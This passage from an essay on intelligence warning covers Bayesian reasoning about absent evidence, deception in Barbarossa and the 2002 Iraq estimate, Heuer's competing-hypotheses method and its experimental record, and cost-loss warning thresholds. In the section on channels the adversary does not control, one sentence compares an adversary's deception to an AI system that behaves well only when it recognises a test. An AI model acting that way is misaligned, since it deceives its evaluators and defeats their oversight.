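Germany benefited in this way in the 1920s, when it rearmed in violation of the Treaty of Versailles. Godson and Wirtz describe "Advertising Squadrons" that supposedly offered skywriting but were in fact the first operational units of a new air force. Allied inspectors found violations but no convincing evidence that they were systematic, and accepted innocent explanations. When the inspections ended, a British naval inspector told his German counterpart that "not one word you uttered was true" and thanked him for making the information believable.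 Godson and Wirtz also blame a lack of political will, so better evidence might not have led to action.

A government may have to act without decisive evidence, but a lack of evidence is not itself a sign of danger, because a state that is not planning an attack will also leave no evidence of one.

### What silence does to the probability

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that state X is planning an attack, and then searches for ammunition dumps near the border. If X is not planning an attack, the analyst still has a 5 per cent chance of mistaking something harmless for a dump, and so a 95 per cent chance of finding nothing. If X is planning an attack, the chance of finding nothing depends on how well X hides its dumps. The last row of the table covers a different kind of missing evidence, in which X's army suddenly stops using its radios.

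| Observation | Chance if X is planning an attack | Chance if X is not | Probability of an attack afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| No dumps found; X hides them badly | 10% | 95% | 3% |
| No dumps found; X hides them well | 70% | 95% | 16% |
| No dumps found; X hides them perfectly | 95% | 95% | 20% |
| Army radios fall silent | 60% | 3% | 83% |

Finding nothing lowers the probability of an attack if finding nothing is more likely in peace than before an attack. The better X is at hiding its dumps, the less the probability falls, but hiding them cannot raise it above the original 20 per cent. If X hides them perfectly, the search leaves the probability unchanged.

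Radio silence is different because armies normally use their radios. The silence is itself a preparation, and it is much more likely before an attack than in an ordinary week. An adversary who expects analysts to notice the silence can keep up normal radio traffic from the barracks while the troops move without using their radios, a trick on Grabo's list. Normal traffic from such an adversary is poor evidence of peace.

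An analyst cannot count both the discovery of a dump and the failure to find one as evidence for an attack. In the second row, finding a dump would raise the probability from 20 to 60 per cent, and finding nothing would lower it to about 16 per cent. The search has a 10 per cent chance of finding a dump and a 90 per cent chance of finding nothing, and the average of 60 and 16, weighted by those chances, is the original 20 per cent. In any search, if one result would raise the probability, the other has to lower it, even if only slightly.

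Analysts are often unsure how good the adversary is at hiding things. Suppose this analyst thinks X is equally likely to hide its dumps badly or well. A search that finds nothing lowers the probability of an attack from 20 to about 10 per cent. It also raises the probability that X is good at hiding its dumps, if it is planning an attack, from 50 to almost 90 per cent. The analyst should therefore conclude both that an attack is less likely than before and that any attack being planned is probably well hidden.

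### Germany's attack on the Soviet Union in 1941

Germany attacked the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941, in Operation Barbarossa, and caught thousands of Soviet aircraft on the ground. Some blamed Soviet intelligence for the surprise. Others, including Khrushchev, blamed Stalin for ignoring numerous warnings because he would not accept that Hitler was determined to attack. According to a summary in a journal's *Book Reviews*, Whaley's *Codeword Barbarossa* (1973) instead attributed the surprise to a German deception campaign that masked Hitler's intentions.

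The Germans could not hide their build-up along the Soviet border, so they made it look like an exercise connected with an invasion of Britain. They also exploited Stalin's belief that Germany would never attack without first issuing an ultimatum. Whaley wrote that this left Stalin "quite certain, very decisive, and wrong", and Daniel and colleagues consider the case an unusually strong example of misleading deception. A victim who expects an ultimatum will think there is still time to negotiate, and may mistake a firm decision to attack for a bluff.

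Stalin took the absence of a German ultimatum as strong evidence that no attack was imminent. Someone 98 per cent sure that Germany would issue an ultimatum before attacking would divide the odds of an immediate attack by about 50 as long as none had arrived. Even very alarming reports from the border would then have had little effect. But Hitler intended to attack without an ultimatum, so its absence had a likelihood ratio of about 1 and should not have reassured anyone.

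Whaley's explanation and the one that blames Stalin are compatible, because the deception depended on something Stalin already believed. Stalin had also made it dangerous for his intelligence officers to contradict him. We cannot tell from this one case whether he would have believed the warnings if Germany had not tried to deceive him.

On 21 June a German soldier named Alfred Liskov crossed the border and told the Soviet army that the invasion would begin within hours. Moscow sent its border troops an alert at midnight, but it came too late, according to the bookseller BooksDirect's description of Whaley's *Codeword Barbarossa*. Liskov was telling the truth, but attackers also send out false deserters, and the Soviets had little chance to check his story in a few hours.

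### The American estimate of Iraqi weapons in 2002

In October 2002 American intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate that Iraq had biological weapons, probably had chemical weapons and, in most agencies' view, was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. After the United States invaded in March 2003, the Iraq Survey Group searched the country and found no stocks of biological weapons, no substantial stocks of chemical weapons and no sign that Iraq had tried to rebuild its nuclear programme after 1991. A presidential commission, the WMD Commission, investigated the error, and its *Case Study* (2005) shows how analysts came to treat missing evidence as a sign of concealment.

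The agencies first made the opposite mistake. In November 1990 they thought Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, because they had not detected a formal, coordinated programme. After the Gulf War of 1991 they learned that Iraq had been much closer to a weapon than almost anyone had expected. They had overestimated their ability to detect the programme, so they were too reassured by not seeing it. Iraq continued to obstruct and deceive United Nations inspectors. In 2000 Godson and Wirtz compared its behaviour with German rearmament in the 1920s, and noted that nobody seemed to believe Iraq was complying with the United Nations' demands.

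Given this history, the Commission thought it reasonable to suspect that Iraq still had hidden weapons. It criticized analysts for turning that suspicion into a presumption. They began to require proof that Iraq did not have the weapons, when they should have asked for evidence that it did. Although the American government was demanding that Iraq prove it had disarmed, the Commission said analysts should have held themselves to a more objective standard. A government can make such a demand in diplomacy, but its analysts still have to estimate how likely the weapons are to exist.

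Iraq was trying to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, and most agencies thought they were for centrifuges to enrich uranium. Iraq said they were for rockets. The tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in conventional rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996, but analysts called the Iraqi explanation a "cover story". The Commission described the centrifuge theory as "a theory that almost could not be disproved", because analysts treated evidence both for and against it as support.

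Iraq would probably have said the tubes were for rockets whether or not this was true, so its statement had a likelihood ratio close to 1. The analysts had good reason to give the statement little weight, but no reason to count it as evidence for centrifuges. The matching dimensions were more likely if the tubes really were for rockets, so they were evidence for that use.

Analysts were suspicious mainly of reports that contradicted what they already believed. Several human sources said before the war that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction, and intelligence officers treated such reports as disinformation. But they accepted a story about mobile biological weapons laboratories that a source code-named Curveball had made up. When satellite photographs from 2001 contradicted him, analysts attributed the discrepancy to Iraqi deception.

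Grabo thought that analysts who recognised deception should expect an unpleasant surprise, because an adversary would have no other reason to deceive them. But the Iraq Survey Group concluded that Saddam Hussein had destroyed his weapons stocks to get relief from economic sanctions, and continued to obstruct inspectors because he wanted to appear strong at home and abroad. An analyst who thought Iraq was 90 per cent likely to obstruct inspectors if it had weapons, and 60 per cent likely if it did not, should have raised a 50 per cent probability of weapons only to 60 per cent.

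The Commission did not claim that better reasoning would have produced the right answer. Few Iraqis knew what Saddam had decided, and even his senior commanders apparently believed that the weapons existed. But in twelve years the agencies never produced a paper on whether he might have destroyed them. The Commission thought such a paper would at least have made officials aware of the possibility.

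### Stating in advance what would count against the threat

Analysts can guard against such mistakes by writing down, before they look, what they expect to find if the threat is real and if it is not. If they had done this with the tubes, they would have listed "Iraq says they are for rockets" under both possibilities, which means the statement was not evidence for either.

The list of evidence that would change analysts' minds needs to include some that could realistically be obtained. Nuclear analysts at the CIA told the Commission that only specific information from a very well-placed and reliable human source could have convinced them that Iraq was not rebuilding its programme. The CIA had no such source and was unlikely to get that information. The Commission doubted that even a source at the highest level of the Iraqi government would have known what Saddam was thinking.

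Analysts also need to record how much effort went into looking for evidence. American satellites photographed suspected Iraqi weapons sites more than twice as often in 2002 as in 2001. Analysts did not know how much the coverage had grown, so they took the extra pictures as a sign of increased activity at the sites. Similarly, if a satellite is moved to another target and the reports stop, analysts can wrongly conclude that the danger has receded.

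### Looking for channels the adversary does not control

Grabo advised analysts to set aside every report of doubtful origin and gather what they knew to be true and reports from reliable sources that had no reason to deceive. They could then judge everything else against this small set. She thought the advice sounded obvious but that analysts usually did not follow it. She also wanted the people who collected reports to explain how each one had reached them, because an analyst at headquarters can rarely work this out alone.

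Iraq could lie about its plans for the tubes, but some of the best evidence was in the designs of Italian and American rockets, which it could not change. The Iraqi rocket was based on an Italian one, the Medusa. Army specialists had told the CIA that the tubes were too precisely made for rockets, but they later admitted that they had not known the specifications of the Medusa, similar American rockets or the Iraqi rocket itself.

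The inspectors who returned to Iraq late in 2002 provided another check. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) recounts that Mohamed ElBaradei, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told the Security Council in January and March 2003 that the tubes were not suitable for centrifuges. He also reported considerable evidence that Iraq had not restarted its nuclear programme. The inspectors did not have to rely on Iraq's word about the tubes, although Iraq could still have hidden something from them.

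An honest source can still pass on a deception. During the Korean War, American commanders planned a fake landing at Kojo and told only the most senior officers that it was a bluff. The officers in charge of the naval bombardment and the carriers believed the landing was real, so an enemy who intercepted their private messages would have been misled by sincere statements. An adversary who knows which signs analysts watch can also make those signs look normal, much as an AI system that recognises a test may behave well only during the test.

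In an essay published alongside Daniel and Herbig's, Richards Heuer argued that even people who suspect deception tend to favour their first hypothesis. The abstract of his 1981 article, *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception, a Cognitive Process Approach*, describes better collection and greater alertness as often insufficient, and recommends aids to analysis and a staff that specialises in deception.

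Grabo's main check against military deception was to "keep your eyes on the hardware", since an attacker eventually has to use real forces. Friendly statements should not reassure anyone while those forces remain in place or keep growing. This advice would have helped in 1941, when the German army was at the Soviet border, but it is much less useful against a small weapons programme that can operate inside ordinary factories.

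When analysts have no channel they can trust, they should tell officials how little they know and leave the probability roughly where it was. Grabo thought the best defence against deception might be to keep one's own forces ready. A fleet routinely dispersed from Pearl Harbor would have survived even though every assessment of Japan's intentions was wrong.

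## Testing rival explanations with the analysis of competing hypotheses

Richards Heuer thought that analysts cling to their first hypothesis partly because they test one explanation at a time. They pick the answer that seems most likely, look for evidence that fits it, and stop when they have found enough. Much of that evidence may fit other explanations equally well, but they never check. His remedy was the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), in which the analyst tests each item of evidence against several explanations at once. He described it in the CIA's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), a collection of articles he had written between 1978 and 1986.

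After the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the error over Iraqi weapons, the US Congress required intelligence agencies to use structured techniques like the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). Both American and British training manuals include ACH. According to *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018), the American manual cites no evidence for its claim that ACH has "proved to be a highly effective technique".

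### The eight steps

Heuer sets out the procedure in the book's eighth chapter, *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*.

1. List the hypotheses. Analysts with different backgrounds suggest every possibility, however remote, before anyone judges how likely it is.
2. List the evidence and arguments for and against each hypothesis. The list includes the analyst's own assumptions and any expected events that have not occurred.
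3. Draw a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. Take one item at a time and work across the row, asking whether it is consistent with each hypothesis.
4. Refine the matrix. Add, merge or reword hypotheses, and move items that fit all of them equally well to a separate record.
5. Work down each column and try to disprove the hypothesis. The one with the least evidence against it is provisionally the most likely.
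6. Check how far the conclusion depends on a few items, and what would follow if one of them were wrong, misread or planted.
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are relative to one another, and explain why the less likely ones were rejected.
8. Name in advance the developments that would change the conclusion.

When analysts choose which hypotheses to examine, Heuer advises them to keep any that are merely unproven and drop only those that some evidence contradicts. In 1998 American intelligence reported no sign that India would soon test a nuclear weapon, and India then tested several. Heuer argues that ACH would have made analysts consider whether India was hiding its preparations, and whether they could expect to see any evidence if it was. This is plausible, but he was writing after the tests, when it was easy to see which hypothesis analysts had missed.

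Heuer gives little weight to evidence that fits every hypothesis because it does not help an analyst choose between them. He compares it to a fever, from which a doctor can tell that a patient is ill but not which illness the patient has. He concentrates on eliminating hypotheses because one contradictory fact may be enough to reject a hypothesis. Consistent facts do not prove a hypothesis, and an analyst can compile a long list of them for almost any reasonable explanation.

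A fact disproves a hypothesis only if it could not occur were the hypothesis true. Mandel and colleagues suspect that Heuer's rule misapplies the philosopher Karl Popper's account of science. Popper was writing about universal claims such as "all swans are white", which a single black swan refutes. Few reports can refute the claim that a particular country is planning an attack, and most contrary evidence only makes it less probable.

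### A troop build-up in a matrix

Suppose state X has massed troops on its border with state Y. The analyst considers three explanations: X may have decided to attack, it may be threatening Y to win concessions without intending to attack, or it may be holding an exercise. Heuer let analysts choose their own notation, and the matrix below uses the scale Mandel and colleagues describe, from +2 for highly consistent to −2 for highly inconsistent. Only the negative scores are added up.

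| Evidence | Attack | Coercion | Exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. X has moved eight divisions to the border | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 2. X announces that the troops are on an exercise | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 3. X demands a border province from Y | +1 | +2 | −1 |
| 4. X has secretly stocked field hospitals near the border | +2 | −1 | −1 |
| 5. The troops stay after the announced end of the exercise | +1 | +1 | −2 |
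| 6. An officer from X gives Y a copy of an order sending the troops home at the end of the month | −2 | +1 | +1 |
| **Total of minus scores** | **−2** | **−1** | **−4** |
| **Total without item 6** | **0** | **−1** | **−4** |

The eight divisions and X's announcement fit all three explanations, so the analyst can set them aside. The demand for the province and the exercise's overrun are evidence against an innocent exercise, but do little to separate an attack from coercion. Only two of the six items, the hospitals and the leaked order, help the analyst choose between these two most serious explanations, and they point in opposite directions.

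With all six items, coercion ranks first. But X could have sent the officer to reassure Y, and nobody has confirmed the order from another source. If the analyst removes the order, attack ranks first. An official needs to know that the ranking depends on one doubtful document, so the analyst should report both results.

If the analyst established that X had forged the order, they would need to replace the order with the forgery as a new piece of evidence. A government trying to frighten Y would have little reason to persuade Y that the troops were leaving, so the forgery would count against coercion and make an attack more likely.

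The analyst may also need a fourth column for the possibility that X intends to attack only if Y refuses to give up the province, which fits neither "attack" nor "coercion" as the analyst has defined them. For the last step, the analyst could record that an attack would become less likely if the troops went home at the end of the month, and more likely if X moved blood supplies to the border.

### What the matrix leaves out

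The totals are not probabilities. Without the order, attack totals 0 and coercion −1, but an analyst cannot tell from these figures whether an attack is slightly more likely or ten times as likely. The matrix also leaves out the base rate, which is how often similar build-ups have turned out to be attacks, coercion or exercises.

If the analyst estimates how likely each of the three remaining diagnostic items is under each hypothesis, and treats the items as independent, Bayes' rule gives the probabilities in the last two rows. The rows differ only because they start from different prior probabilities.

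| | Attack | Coercion | Exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the demand for the province | 60% | 90% | 10% |
| Chance of the secret hospital stocks | 60% | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of the troops staying on | 80% | 80% | 5% |
| Result if all three hypotheses start equal | 80% | 20% | under 1% |
| Result if they start at 1%, 9% and 90% | 29% | 66% | 5% |

If only one such build-up in a hundred has led to an attack, the probability of an attack is 29 per cent and coercion is more than twice as likely, even though attack scores better in the matrix. An official might well prepare for an attack at that probability, but analysts should not tell the official that attack is the most likely explanation.

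The matrix does not correct for dependent evidence either. If the analyst adds a seventh row for an embassy report that merely repeats the one about the hospitals, coercion then has two minus points in the full matrix and ties with attack.

Adding up only the minus scores wastes information as well. Mandel and colleagues give the example of a hypothesis with four scores of +2 and one of −2. It ranks below a hypothesis with three zeros, one +1 and one −1, although it has far more support. In the troop example, a report that was five times as likely before an attack as otherwise might score +2 for attack and 0 for the other two hypotheses. It would be strong evidence but would not affect the totals.

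The scores also depend on how readily an analyst uses the extreme ratings. Suppose three analysts agree that five items count mildly against hypothesis A and three count more strongly against hypothesis B. They all rate each item against A at −1, for a total of −5. The first analyst rates each item against B at −2, for a total of −6, and prefers A. The second rates two of them at −2 and one at −1, and gets a tie. The third, who rarely uses −2, rates all three at −1, for a total of −3, and prefers B.

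Heuer anticipated some of these problems. He called the ranking by minus signs rough, and wrote that "You, not the matrix, must make the decision." He also suggested that analysts could enter in each cell the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis were true. Bayes' rule combines these probabilities with a base rate, but Heuer's eight steps do not include that calculation.

### What the experiments found

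In experiments, ACH has not reliably reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. It also has not made people's probability judgments more accurate or coherent.

*Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004) reported an early test, which a journal published in 2008 with Paul Lehner as first author. The 24 participants were employees of a research company, and half had worked as intelligence analysts. They had to judge what caused an explosion in a gun turret of the battleship USS *Iowa* in 1989. Nobody has conclusively explained the explosion. A crewman might have rammed the powder bags too hard, friction might have caused a spark, or the gun captain might have planted a device.

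All 24 participants read 60 items of evidence in four rounds and divided 100 points among the three explanations after each round. The early items favoured the crewman and the gun captain, while the later ones made friction look more likely. Twelve participants learned ACH and filled in a matrix as they read. The other twelve received no training and rated the evidence only at the end.

Participants seldom mistook evidence against a hypothesis for evidence in its favour. Their bias was mostly in how they weighed evidence, rating it as more favourable to hypotheses they were already confident in. The correlation between prior confidence and these ratings was 0.28 with ACH and 0.36 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. ACH also did not make people significantly more willing to abandon their first choice.

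Among participants who had never worked as analysts, the correlation was 0.19 with ACH and 0.77 without. Among experienced analysts it was 0.30 with ACH and 0.18 without, again a difference that could be due to chance. The result for novices is the best experimental evidence that ACH can reduce confirmation bias, but it comes from only twelve people. The researchers had not planned the comparison when they recruited participants, and their statistical test treated nine observations from each person as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

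Mandel and colleagues tested accuracy directly, using a problem with a calculable answer. They randomly divided 50 British intelligence analysts, with an average of about 14 months' experience, into two equal groups. One group received ACH training and had to use the method, while the other could work however it liked and was trained afterwards. The analysts had to judge which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population and how common twelve characteristics, such as speaking a certain language, were in each tribe.

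If the characteristics were independent within each tribe, the correct probabilities were 46 per cent for the Conda, 31 for the Dengo, 15 for the Bango and 8 for the Acanda. The ACH group's answers differed from these figures by an average of 26 percentage points, and the other group's by 21. Random answers would have differed by 33. The gap between the groups was not statistically significant. The data are compatible with ACH making answers anything from about 2 points better to 11 points worse, so the experiment is stronger evidence against a large benefit than for harm.

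The analysts' probabilities for the four tribes should have added up to 100 per cent. On average they added up to 177 per cent in the ACH group and 154 per cent in the other, and this difference was not significant either. However, the ACH group was much better at judging which characteristics were useful. Its ratings correlated at 0.68 with a mathematical measure of usefulness, compared with 0.17 for the other group. Working across the rows seems to have helped analysts recognise diagnostic evidence, but they did not use that knowledge to produce better probabilities.

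One reason may be that they ignored the sizes of the tribes. An analyst who combined all twelve characteristics perfectly but treated the tribes as equally common would rank the Acanda first, at about 36 per cent, although they are the least likely of the four. In *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) examined what the same 50 analysts wrote during the experiment. Only three of the 25 ACH users took account of the base rates, compared with 13 of the 25 who did not use ACH. Nine ACH users and eight of the others chose the right tribe.

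Most of the trained analysts did not follow the method fully. Only five of the 25 relied solely on evidence against the hypotheses, as they had been taught, and 19 added up evidence on both sides. These analysts had just finished a half-day course and had the instructions in front of them, so analysts in an office may well do no better. This weakens a possible defense of ACH, that the experiment tested a poorly executed version of it. Dhami and colleagues also cite a 2007 report by Trent, Voshell and Patterson that army intelligence officers resisted using ACH even after training and repeated instructions.

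In a 2016 experiment, published in 2019, Martha Whitesmith had participants assess a more realistic case, a disguised version of the intelligence on Iraq's biological and nuclear weapons. The form of ACH that the British Cabinet Office taught to intelligence staff did not significantly reduce the proportion of participants who showed confirmation bias or whose judgments depended on the order in which they read the evidence. The possibility of deception or dishonesty had the most influence on whether participants believed a report.

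*Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making* (2020) also tested ACH on criminal evidence. Participants with and without the method preferred questions about information that might clear the suspect, and rated such evidence as more important. The researchers had expected a bias toward incriminating evidence. Since neither group showed it, the experiment could not establish whether ACH would reduce it. The participants also seem, again, not to have applied the method properly.

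*Applying Epistemology to Intelligence Analysis* (2025), an article in the CIA journal *Studies in Intelligence*, questions whether correcting biases is the right aim. It argues that Heuer wrongly reduced analysis to psychology and that analysts need a theory of how to produce knowledge. It recommends abductive reasoning, which means inferring the explanation that would best account for the evidence. The argument is conceptual and leaves open whether analysts trained in abductive reasoning would make better judgments.

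### Transparency, teamwork and realistic problems

Defenders of ACH can reply that it has purposes besides accuracy. Heuer said the matrix leaves an "audit trail" that lets others see what evidence an analyst considered and how. If two analysts disagree, they can compare their matrices and find the piece of evidence or assumption they disagree about.

A matrix makes some parts of an analysis easier to inspect. In the troop example, anyone can see that the choice between attack and coercion depends on the hospitals and the leaked order. In the tribe experiment, 15 of the 25 ACH users checked how sensitive their conclusions were to a change in assumptions, while only one of the participants who didn't use ACH did so. That is good evidence that ACH prompts people to make a useful check.

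The evidence that the audit trail is reliable is weaker. Dhami and colleagues found that only 16 of the 25 ACH users reached a final conclusion matching their own revised matrix. In the other group, all 16 analysts whose reasoning could be checked reached a conclusion that matched their reasoning. Only one ACH user applied the scoring rule consistently from one item to the next. Heuer allows analysts to disagree with the matrix but tells them to add whatever they left out of it. If they don't, a reader who relies on the matrix will misunderstand how they reached their conclusion.

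There is little direct evidence about teamwork. Dhami and colleagues describe an experiment by Convertino and others (2008) in which nine groups of three students used a collaborative form of ACH. Confirmation bias remained in all the groups and was stronger in those whose members started with similar beliefs. Because every group used ACH, the experiment cannot show whether they would have done worse without it. Ramsey and Boerner's study of indicators gives the claim some indirect support, since its judges resolved much of their disagreement after explaining their scores in writing.

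Another defence is that short laboratory tasks are unlike intelligence work. Real analysts may have hundreds of reports, some of them false, and nobody gives them a complete list of hypotheses. Mandel and colleagues accept that their task was artificial but see no reason why a method that failed on an easy problem should help with a harder one. This is a strong reply when it comes to combining evidence, because real analysts must also account for base rates and for reports that are not independent.

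It is weaker for the parts of ACH that the task did not test. A matrix may help more when analysts have too much evidence to remember than when twelve characteristics fit on a page, although it brought no clear overall benefit in the *Iowa* experiment, which used 60 items. The tribe experiment gave analysts all four hypotheses, so it could not show whether ACH helps people think of one they would have missed. Such help might have mattered before the Iraq war, when no agency paper considered whether Saddam Hussein had destroyed his weapons. To test this, researchers would have to give analysts a realistic file without a list of explanations and compare how often those using ACH and those working without it thought of the right explanation.

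## How much evidence is enough: the costs of missing and of false alarm

An official told there is a 29 per cent chance of an attack still has to decide whether that is enough to prepare for one. The answer depends on what the preparations cost and how much harm they would prevent, as well as on the evidence. The warning threshold is the probability above which issuing a warning, or acting on it, is worthwhile. It is often far below 50 per cent, because preparing for an attack usually does much less harm than suffering one unprepared.

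### Deriving the threshold

Meteorologists use a simple model of this decision. *Predictability and economic value*, a paper on weather forecasting, traces it to Ångström in 1922. Somebody faces a possible loss L, perhaps from ice on a road, and can pay a cost C for protection. Military preparations rarely prevent all the damage of an attack, so the calculation for strategic warning must also include e, the share of the loss that the response prevents.

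Take state Y again, with troops from state X massed on its border. Y can send reinforcements at a cost of 1 unit. An attack on an unprepared Y would cost it 50 units, and the reinforcements would avert 60 per cent of that, or 30 units. If p is the probability of an attack, Y's expected losses are:

- without reinforcements, pL, or 50p
- with reinforcements, C + p(1 − e)L, or 1 + 20p

Y does better to reinforce when

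p > C / (eL)

which is 1 in 30, or about 3.3 per cent. If Y reinforced every time the probability stood at exactly that level, no attack would come on 29 occasions out of 30, and Y would still break even.

This leaves out the danger that the response itself starts a war. Let q be the chance that reinforcing provokes a conflict that would not otherwise have occurred. That can happen only if X was not going to attack anyway, so the expected cost is q(1 − p)L, and the threshold becomes

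p > (C + qL) / (eL + qL)

With q at 2 per cent and a loss of 50, the threshold is 2 in 31, or about 6.5 per cent. A 2 per cent risk of provoking a war nearly doubles the threshold because Y's expected loss from that risk is almost as large as the cost of the reinforcements.

The threshold also determines how strong the evidence has to be. If Y starts from a prior probability of 1 per cent, it needs evidence that multiplies the odds of an attack by 3.4 to pass the lower threshold and by 6.8 to pass the higher one. The evidence would have to multiply the odds by 99 to make an attack as likely as not. A government that waits until an attack is probable may therefore be demanding evidence many times stronger than its own interests require.

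Officials may not need to settle every disagreement about the prior either. In the earlier example of three indications, analysts who started at 1 to 20 per cent all ended above 6.5 per cent, so they could disagree widely and still support the same decision. Only an analyst who started at 0.1 per cent would have ended below the threshold.

### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes a single choice, made now, between one response and none. It measures lives, money and lost territory on one scale. It also assumes that Y cares only about average losses. A government that might not survive the attack could reasonably accept higher average losses to reduce that risk, which would lower the threshold.

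The probability p is the chance of an attack if Y does nothing. If reinforcing might deter X, e should include the attacks it prevents. The calculation with provocation also assumes that Y would lose the full 50 units in a war it provokes, even though its reinforcements would already be in place. If they reduced the damage from that war by 60 per cent too, the threshold would be about 4.6 per cent.

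A false alarm may also do harm in the next crisis. Roulston and Smith (2004) modified the weather model so that people become less willing to follow warnings as false alarms accumulate. They found that a forecaster can then do better by setting the threshold above the ratio of cost to loss. The same reasoning applies to a government whose officials stop listening, as readers of the Watch Committee's reports on Laos began to do in 1969. But a higher threshold also means more missed attacks. Explaining beforehand that most warnings issued at a low probability will not come true may keep officials listening without raising the threshold.

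### Pearl Harbor at 10 per cent

On 27 November 1941 the Navy Department opened a message to its commanders by calling it "a war warning". *Pearl Harbor Warnings*, from OLLI at George Mason University, reproduces the text. The department expected Japan to make an aggressive move within days and named the Philippines, the Thai or Kra Peninsula and possibly Borneo as likely targets. It did not mention Hawaii. It told commanders to carry out "an appropriate defensive deployment". The battleships at Pearl Harbor were still in port when Japanese aircraft attacked on 7 December.

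Grabo remarks that a judgment of even a 10 per cent probability of an attack on Pearl Harbor itself would probably have dispersed the fleet. The war warning gave no such probability. At Y's costs, 10 per cent would justify a response even with the risk of provocation. The Navy's costs were different, but the formula implies that dispersal was worthwhile at 10 per cent only if it would have averted at least ten times as much loss in an attack as it cost.

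Grabo's argument seems plausible. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2018) mentions lost training as the main cost of sending the ships to sea, and ships leaving their own harbour would hardly have provoked Japan. The benefit is less certain, because the Navy raised and repaired most of the ships that sank in the shallow harbour, which it could not have done in deep water. Grabo was also guessing how officials would have reacted to a judgment that nobody gave them.

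### Alerting now or waiting

Blum and Paté-Cornell built a mathematical model of an analyst who must choose every twelve hours between issuing an alert and waiting for more evidence. They applied it to the ten days before Pearl Harbor, with the analyst trying to work out where the Japanese aircraft carriers were and which of six targets they were heading for.

On 26 November American radio intelligence placed the carriers in Japanese home waters. The force then sailed under strict radio silence, while American codebreakers still had large gaps in their knowledge of Japanese military codes, according to the National WWII Museum's *US Intelligence Failures at Pearl Harbor*. The Office of Naval Intelligence took the silence to mean that the carriers were still at home.

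Blum and Paté-Cornell assumed that silence was 80 per cent likely if the carriers were in home waters or in the open Pacific beyond range of any target, 50 per cent likely if they were near a target, and 20 per cent likely if they were near China or Japan's island bases. The analyst could not tell from the silence whether the carriers were at home or far out at sea, but it was evidence against their being near Manila. As the silence continued, the estimated chance of an imminent attack on Manila fell and the chance of one on Oahu, where Pearl Harbor lies, slowly rose.

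The model repeatedly updates the probabilities of the carriers' positions, projects their movements forward, and compares the expected cost of an alert now with that of an alert later. An alert about Oahu had to come at least two days before the attack to be useful. Blum and Paté-Cornell assumed that American leaders wanted to postpone the costs of war, so they discounted future costs by 1.5 per cent a day. This discount gives the analyst a reason to wait, but not so long that the fleet can no longer respond.

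Under the model, Oahu would have gone on alert on 2 December, when the chance of an attack there in the next few days was too small to show on their graph. Even on 6 December they put the chance of an attack within a week at only 2.5 per cent, below Y's lower threshold. The alert came so early because they set the cost of a surprise attack on Oahu at 1 and the cost of an alert at 0.00001. With those figures, an alert that averted the whole loss would be worth issuing at any probability above 0.001 per cent.

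Blum and Paté-Cornell found no record of how American leaders had weighed the harm of a missed attack against that of a false alarm, and say that only "the authors' sense of history" justifies the numbers they used. They also assume that war will eventually come, so an alert can be premature but never entirely false. Their result illustrates how an alert can be justified even when an attack is very unlikely, but it is weak evidence that the Navy should have issued one on 2 December. The model also cannot show an analyst that the prior is wrong. Before considering the silence, Blum and Paté-Cornell assigned a probability of 85.5 per cent to the carriers heading for Manila Bay and 9.5 per cent to their heading for Oahu.

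Their 9.5 per cent is close to Grabo's 10, but it is the chance that Oahu was the carriers' next target at any date. An official could use that figure to decide whether to order more aircraft for Hawaii, which would take months to arrive. To decide whether to keep ships at sea this week, the official would need the chance of an attack this week, which is much smaller.

In simpler cases, one can calculate the value of waiting by hand. Say Y puts the chance of an attack at 5 per cent and ignores the risk of provocation. Reinforcing now saves 0.5 units on average. Y could instead spend a week searching for evidence and reinforce only if it found some. The search would find evidence 60 per cent of the time if X is planning an attack and 5 per cent of the time if it is not. If reinforcements sent a week later would still avert half the loss, waiting saves about 0.67 units, so Y should wait. If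 they would avert only 30 per cent of it, waiting saves about 0.37 units, and Y should reinforce at once. Waiting for more evidence is worthwhile only if the evidence could change the decision and a later response would still work.

### The burdens to investigate, to warn and to act

People who argue over whether there is "enough evidence" may be thinking of different decisions. Investigating a report, warning an official about it and acting on the warning have different consequences, so they require different amounts of evidence.

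Investigation is usually the least costly option. If Y could carry out the same search at a cost of 0.02 units without delaying its response, the search would be worthwhile whenever the probability of an attack was above about 0.4 per cent. Starting from that probability, a discovery would raise it to almost 5 per cent, enough to justify reinforcement if there were no danger of provoking X. A probability of 0.4 per cent can therefore justify a search even if it is too low to justify action.

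An analyst should warn when the official has a useful decision to make, which may be well before large preparations are justified. For example, Y might cancel its soldiers' leave at a cost of 0.1 units and avert a tenth of the loss. That is worth doing if the probability of attack is above 2 per cent, so the official needs to hear about the threat by the time the probability reaches that level. The warning takes some of the official's attention and may reduce the analyst's credibility, but the analyst can limit both effects by stating plainly that the attack is unlikely.

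Action requires the most evidence, especially if it is expensive, hard to reverse or likely to provoke the adversary. The evidence may also have to persuade other people. On 22 August 1962 John McCone, the Director of Central Intelligence, told President Kennedy that he suspected the Soviet Union was preparing to put offensive missiles in Cuba. McCone's suspicion was a good reason to look for missiles, but Kennedy could hardly have used it to justify a blockade to Congress or to America's allies. On 14 October a reconnaissance aircraft photographed the missile sites, which gave Kennedy evidence he could show them.

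Governments can set too high a standard for action without noticing. Copple (2024), in *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, argues that dividing warnings into "ambiguous" and "unambiguous" ones gives policy-makers a false sense of security. A government that plans to mobilise only after an unambiguous warning is requiring near-certainty, even if nobody has compared the costs of a miss and a false alarm to justify that standard.

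### Who should set the thresholds

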